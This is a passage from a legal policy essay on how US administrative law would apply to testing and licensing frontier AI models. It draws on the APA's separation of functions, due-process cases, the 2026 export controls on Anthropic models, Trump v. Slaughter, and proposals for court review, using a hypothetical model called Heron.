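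Having people argue opposite sides may also help. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to make investigators search hard. Suppose one person has to look for reasons both to release Heron and to withhold it. Strong evidence on both sides can cancel out and lead to the same decision as no evidence, so a superior who sees only the decision can't tell hard work from idleness. If each side has its own advocate, who gains when the decision goes their way, both advocates have a reason to keep looking.

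On this reasoning, a promotion office could usefully document what hospitals would gain from Heron while a laboratory tried to make it fail, as long as a third body made the decision. But advocates also have a reason to hide whatever hurts their case, so the third body would need the raw test records as well as the arguments.

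## What the law on separation of functions requires

A body that hears two advocates and then rules works much like a court. American law makes some federal agencies work this way through the principle of separation of functions, under which people who investigate or argue a case should not also decide it. The principle covers less than its name suggests, because Congress could lawfully let one agency both test Heron and rule on its release, and the main statute would do little to keep officials who promote AI out of the decision.

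### From the stockyards to the Administrative Procedure Act

By the 1930s many agencies wrote rules, investigated companies and then decided the resulting cases. In 1937 a committee advising President Roosevelt objected that the independent commissions acted as both prosecutor and judge. The next year, in *Morgan v. United States*, the Supreme Court threw out the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock traders at the Kansas City stockyards. Officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings and discussed them in private, and the traders never had a chance to reply.

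In 1939 the Attorney General set up a committee to study reform. Its members agreed on a good deal but split sharply over how to separate functions, according to *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* (Shulman, 1981). A minority wanted one agency to make policy and another to decide cases, much as the Internal Revenue Service collects taxes and the Tax Court hears disputes about them. The majority thought that would cost too much and duplicate work, so it preferred to keep prosecutors and deciders in one agency and forbid them to discuss a case privately. Both sides accepted that some barrier was needed because, as the committee wrote, a "man who has buried himself on one side of an issue" can't judge it dispassionately.

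Congress took the majority's side in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs how most federal agencies make rules and decide cases.

### Section 554, clause by clause

The rule on separation of functions is in section 554 of the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*. Under subsection (a), the section applies only where another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", which means a formal, trial-like proceeding with evidence and witnesses. If Congress told a regulator to approve or reject frontier models without requiring such a hearing, section 554 would not apply.

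Subsection (a) also lists six exceptions, and two of them matter for AI. One covers decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". If a law barred the sale of any model that broke into more than half of the test networks, Heron would be barred because it broke into 31 of 50, and its developer would get no formal hearing under this section. If an official also had to weigh the benefits to hospitals, the decision would no longer rest solely on a test. The other exception covers military and foreign affairs functions.

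Subsection (d) requires the separation. The official who hears the evidence, usually an administrative law judge, must also write the first decision. That official may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact or work under somebody who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. In a formal case about Heron, the judge could not report to the laboratory's director, and could ask the laboratory whether any of the 31 networks resembled a hospital's only if the developer could take part.

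The next sentence bars anyone who investigates or prosecutes a case from taking part in the decision or advising on it, in that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The engineer who attacked Heron could therefore testify about the results but could not help draft the ruling.

The subsection has three exemptions. One concerns public utilities and carriers. Another lifts the whole subsection when an agency is "determining applications for initial licenses", which is what a gatekeeper would do with a new model. The third covers the agency itself and the members of the body that heads it, so a commissioner can approve an investigation and later vote on the outcome. Even where the subsection applies, it separates the functions of staff but not those of the agency's heads, as did the Atomic Energy Commission's internal separation after 1961.

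A single body that tests models and licenses their use would therefore usually be lawful. The section also does very little about a dual mandate, because officials in a promotion office neither investigate nor prosecute. The ban on advising does not cover them, so the head of the agency could ask for their views before ruling on Heron.

### Why first licences are different

Congress exempted initial licences because it thought granting one was more like making a rule than trying a case. A decision to let an airline fly a new route, for example, depends mostly on policy and general facts about travel. Nobody is accused of wrongdoing, and the decision-maker benefits from talking to the agency's experts.

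Shulman argues that the exemption is narrower than it looks. In its report on the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that agencies should not use the exemption where a case was "accusatory in form" and depended on sharply disputed facts. Shulman takes "accusatory" to mean a charge of breaking a law or rule. On this view, if officials wanted to refuse Heron a licence because its developer had lied about an earlier model, they should keep the investigators out of the decision. But an agency could dispute that limit because it is in a committee report and not in the statute.

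Renewals, suspensions and revocations fall outside the exemption, which would produce some odd results for AI. The testers could privately advise on Heron's first licence, but if the agency tried to revoke it in a formal hearing a month later, they might not be allowed to advise on that decision. Updates would also cause trouble, since developers change their models constantly. In 1947 the Justice Department read the exemption as covering changes that a licensee requests, but a federal appeals court took a narrower view ten years later. Shulman considers these distinctions outdated where an agency changes a licence on scientific grounds, without accusing anyone. Committees in both houses proposed removing the exemption in 1980, but their bills did not pass.

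Agencies may build higher walls than the act demands, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. It barred private contact between its commissioners and its staff even in initial licensing cases. After Three Mile Island, the president's commission called the rules "unnecessarily stringent", and the NRC's own inquiry complained that they cut the commissioners off from the people who knew most about safety. (Shulman was on leave at the NRC when he wrote his article, though he spoke only for himself.)

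The Environmental Protection Agency tried a looser approach when it considered a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. It told its staff to take no side at the hearing, and those who had stayed neutral could then advise the agency's head. An anti-nuclear group sued, arguing that the staff had a duty to fight for the environment, and lost.

For a frontier model, the EPA's method looks more practical than the NRC's, because a gatekeeper will seldom understand a cyber evaluation without help, and the people who ran it can best explain it. But if the testers stay neutral so that they can advise, someone else has to argue against release.

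### Withrow v. Larkin and the constitutional minimum

A developer who gets no help from the statute can turn to the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. But due process doesn't require separate agencies either. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical examining board had investigated a doctor and planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the board because, in the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, it would be ruling on "charges evolving from its own investigation".

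The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that having the same body investigate and decide a case does not, "without more", create an unconstitutional risk of bias. Judges presume that officials are honest, so a challenger has to show actual bias or circumstances in which the risk of bias is too high to tolerate.

A financial incentive to convict can violate a defendant's right to due process. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for breaking the prohibition laws and received a fee only when he convicted them. The Supreme Court found that this violated due process. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the mayor kept nothing for himself, but fines and fees from his court supplied a large part of the village's income, in some years nearly half. The Court ruled against that arrangement too, because a mayor responsible for the village's finances might be tempted to convict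 people to maintain that income.

A body that only tests faces fewer procedural requirements. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), Louisiana officials accused of keeping Black citizens from voting wanted the federal Civil Rights Commission to name their accusers and allow cross-examination. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the commission did not have to, since it only found facts and decided nobody's rights. By the same reasoning, a laboratory without a veto could probably report that Heron was dangerous without first holding a trial-like hearing, and the developer would make its case to the gatekeeper instead. Separating testing from decisions about access could therefore make testing quicker.

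Due process may protect a developer only weakly before its first approval, because it isn't clear that anyone has a right to a licence they don't yet hold. A company whose model was already on sale would have a better claim. Mark and Scher (2025), whose paper *Governing AI R&D* broadly supports approval rules, call the due process concerns about an approval system "negligible", but they advise regulators to spell out what a developer is entitled to and from when.

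### Would a duty to promote count as bias?

A challenger could rely on *Ward*, where the mayor had no personal stake but had a public duty that conflicted with judging fairly. One could say the same of an official who must keep the country ahead in AI.

The comparison fails because each conviction brought the village money, whereas approving Heron would bring an agency nothing except, perhaps, a better record on exports. Courts also accept that officials have views on policy. In 1948 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission decide a case about a pricing system that the Commission had already told Congress was illegal. A judge would probably see a duty to promote AI as a policy that Congress was free to choose. The AEC licensed reactors under a dual mandate for two decades without the Supreme Court finding any denial of due process.

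When an agency promotes an industry, its bias is also hard to challenge in practice, because it usually favours the applicant, who won't complain. A court might not let members of the public sue over a risk they share with everyone else. A developer would have a stronger case if it lost out to a rival that the agency was openly backing.

It is easier to challenge a decision because an official prejudged a particular company than because of a mission statement. In 1970 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC decision because the commission's chairman had made a speech that seemed to assume the accused company's guilt. Emil Michael publicly called Dario Amodei a liar. An official who had said that about a developer's chief executive would be open to a similar objection if he later had to judge that developer's model in a formal case.

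A court might well also object under *Ward* if an AI regulator kept a share of the fines it imposed and relied on them for much of its budget. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a Labor Department office to recover some of its costs from penalties, but the sums were less than one percent of its budget and the official was acting more like a prosecutor than a judge. So if a dual mandate is a mistake, it will almost certainly be up to legislators to end it.

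### How little of this applied in 2026

OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6. No statute required a hearing, and there was probably no order for a court to set aside, since courts generally review an agency's final actions, not its informal discussions. The company might have argued that the request was a disguised threat, but that would have meant a dispute with the government during a launch.

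The June executive order includes a clause, common in such orders, under which it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. A company therefore can't use the order to challenge its absence from a list of trusted partners, though it keeps whatever rights it has under other laws. Section 554 would not help a developer that disputed a ruling by the director of the National Security Agency either, because no statute requires a hearing, the ruling may rest entirely on a test, and the agency is part of the military.

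The last of those exceptions matters more than it did in 1946, when Congress wrote the act. Donohue (2026) observes in *The National Security Administrative State* that far more federal bodies now work on threats to the country. Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a developer can repeat its own tests but can't show that Heron falls below a threshold the developer isn't allowed to see.

The export controls on Fable and Mythos were a formal legal measure, but Congress had removed most of the usual protections for such measures. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Those sections contain the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on making regulations and deciding cases, including the separation of functions, and its general right to judicial review. Howard Lutnick could therefore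 act on a tip, decide the matter and hear Anthropic's objections himself without breaching section 554. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, but other provisions let the department withhold much of its licensing information.

Even when a department is exempt from procedural requirements, courts can usually still hear claims that it went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

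The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted every foreign national. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet exports anything, because the customer receives answers but never the model's weights or code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access alone did not count as releasing a technology, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's best reply would be that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by using its answers to train another model.

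In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the letter, Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his larger complaint as the lack of a coherent legal standard for when the government should use this power.

### The lawsuits

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the controls in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It asked a judge to throw out the directive, which it said had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its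 authority under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

No judge ruled on that argument. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion dropped the case once it had access again. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no precedent to cite. An 18-day restriction can do a lot of damage and still end before a court rules on the merits.

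Courts have ruled in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though on a different measure. On 27 August a federal judge in California held that the Defense Department acted unlawfully when it designated the company a supply-chain risk (Faegre Drinker (2026)). The judge found that the department was retaliating for public criticism rather than responding to a credible threat (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals panel in Washington later accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

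A court can find bias in a national security decision if the evidence is good enough, but judges can also defer to the government in the same dispute. A developer would be unwise to count on either outcome.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For most of the past century, Congress could also protect a decision-maker from pressure by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935.

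In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Executive power includes writing binding rules, ruling on cases inside the agency and suing companies on the government's behalf.

Licensing frontier models would almost certainly count as exercising executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises this power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Two weeks before the ruling, the Brennan Center wrote that only Congress could establish an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Congress can still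 create that authority, but it probably can't stop a president from dismissing the people who run it.

A body that only tested models might be safer from presidential control. The Court did not reject the idea that an agency exercising no executive power can be independent of the president, and it cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that treated gathering information differently from enforcing the law. If a laboratory studied models that developers lent it and reported to Congress, Congress might be able to protect the laboratory's director from removal. That protection would be more doubtful if the laboratory could force a developer to hand over its weights. This is a new argument for separating testing models from deciding who may use them, though no court has ruled on it.

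The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. On the same day, it upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why the majority's reasoning should not apply to those tribunals, and predicted "chaos" as judges and agencies tried to work out the ruling's limits.

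### Walls, votes and contact with the White House

Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions, even if it can't protect the people who make them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general procedural rules.

An AI licensing act could require a formal hearing for contested refusals and remove the exemption for initial licences. It could also cover people whom section 554(d) leaves out, for instance by requiring the promotion office to put its views on the public record. To avoid the NRC's problem, it could let the gatekeeper consult experts who have not argued for either side.

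Contact with the White House is the more sensitive matter. In formal cases, the Administrative Procedure Act forbids interested outsiders from privately lobbying the decision-makers. In a 1993 dispute over logging in spotted owl habitat, a federal appeals court held that the ban covers the president and his staff. The rule would stop a White House adviser from calling the gatekeeper about Heron during a formal hearing. It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a challenge after *Slaughter*, and a president could still dismiss a gatekeeper whose rulings he disliked.

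Voting rules are another option. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, and no party could hold more than three seats, the majority party would need a vote from someone outside the party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. A deadlock would keep Heron off the market if the law required a license to sell it, but would leave it on sale if the commission had to issue an emergency order to stop sales.

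### Separate judges for workplace safety

Congress adopted something close to the 1941 minority's plan when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. The Labor Department writes workplace safety standards, inspects employers and issues citations. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation, and the case then goes to a separate three-member body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. Either side can take the commission's decision to a federal appeals court.

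The review commission decides cases but does not make policy. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that when the department and the commission have different reasonable readings of an unclear standard, courts should follow the department's. AI licensing might work the same way. One agency would set the standard, test Heron and refuse the licence. A tribunal would then decide whether the evidence supported the refusal, without replacing the agency's view of acceptable risk with its own.

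That would protect developers better than the public, since nobody can contest an approval unless the law allows it. A small tribunal is also easy to disable. The review commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and couldn't decide appeals for more than two years. A stalled appeal matters more to a developer than to a factory that is still operating, because the developer's model may be obsolete by the time anyone hears the case.

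### Court approval and congressional override

Federal judges hold office for life, so *Slaughter* gives a president no new power over them. Most proposals for a power to block models therefore involve the courts, but they differ on when.

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models that would let the executive act first. The proposal would require disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government used, including for open-weight models. The June controls would then have come with published reasons and a right to challenge them, despite the exemptions in export law. A similar proposal in War on the Rocks adds strict time limits and keeps the burden of proof on the government throughout. It also calls for Congress to create both an evaluator and the authority to act on its findings, which it treats as separate problems.

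In the week of the June controls, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill that leaked in October would limit that authority by requiring the government to persuade a court before it could block a model. This requirement would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would also protect the developer of a model that really was dangerous until the case ended.

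An invented example shows why it matters whether the government acts before or after a court rules. Suppose a dangerous Heron does 9 units of harm for each day on sale, a safe Heron is worth 1 unit a day to the public, and a court takes ten days to rule. If there is a 20 percent chance that Heron is dangerous, leaving it on sale until the ruling causes 18 units of harm on average (0.2 × 9 × 10). Withholding it loses the public 8 units of benefit on average (0.8 × 1 × 10), so the government should act first. At a 5 percent chance, the expected harm is 4.5 units and the expected lost benefit is 9.5, so the government should wait for the court. A court that ruled in two days would cut all of these losses by four-fifths, which may matter more than whether the government or the court acts first.

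The calculation assumes that the government can still withdraw Heron after losing ten days, which would not be true of an open-weight model.

Surveillance law offers a compromise. The Attorney General can authorise an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could let an official restrict Heron at once and have the order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a week. The special court's judges also read classified evidence, which would help if the case against Heron depended on intelligence. But they usually hear only the government's side, so a court for AI models would need lawyers with security clearances to argue for the developer.

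The standard of proof could matter as much as the timing. If a judge had to find that catastrophe was likely, a 20 percent chance might not be enough to withhold Heron, even though withholding it would be the better choice in the example. Hashim's objection that Anthropic's draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop is strongest on this point. Under the export-control statute, Lutnick didn't have to convince a judge of anything before he acted.

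The Center for American Progress also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overturn an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to lift a restriction the president supports. If restrictions instead expired after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend them, the president would need Congress's approval to keep one in place.
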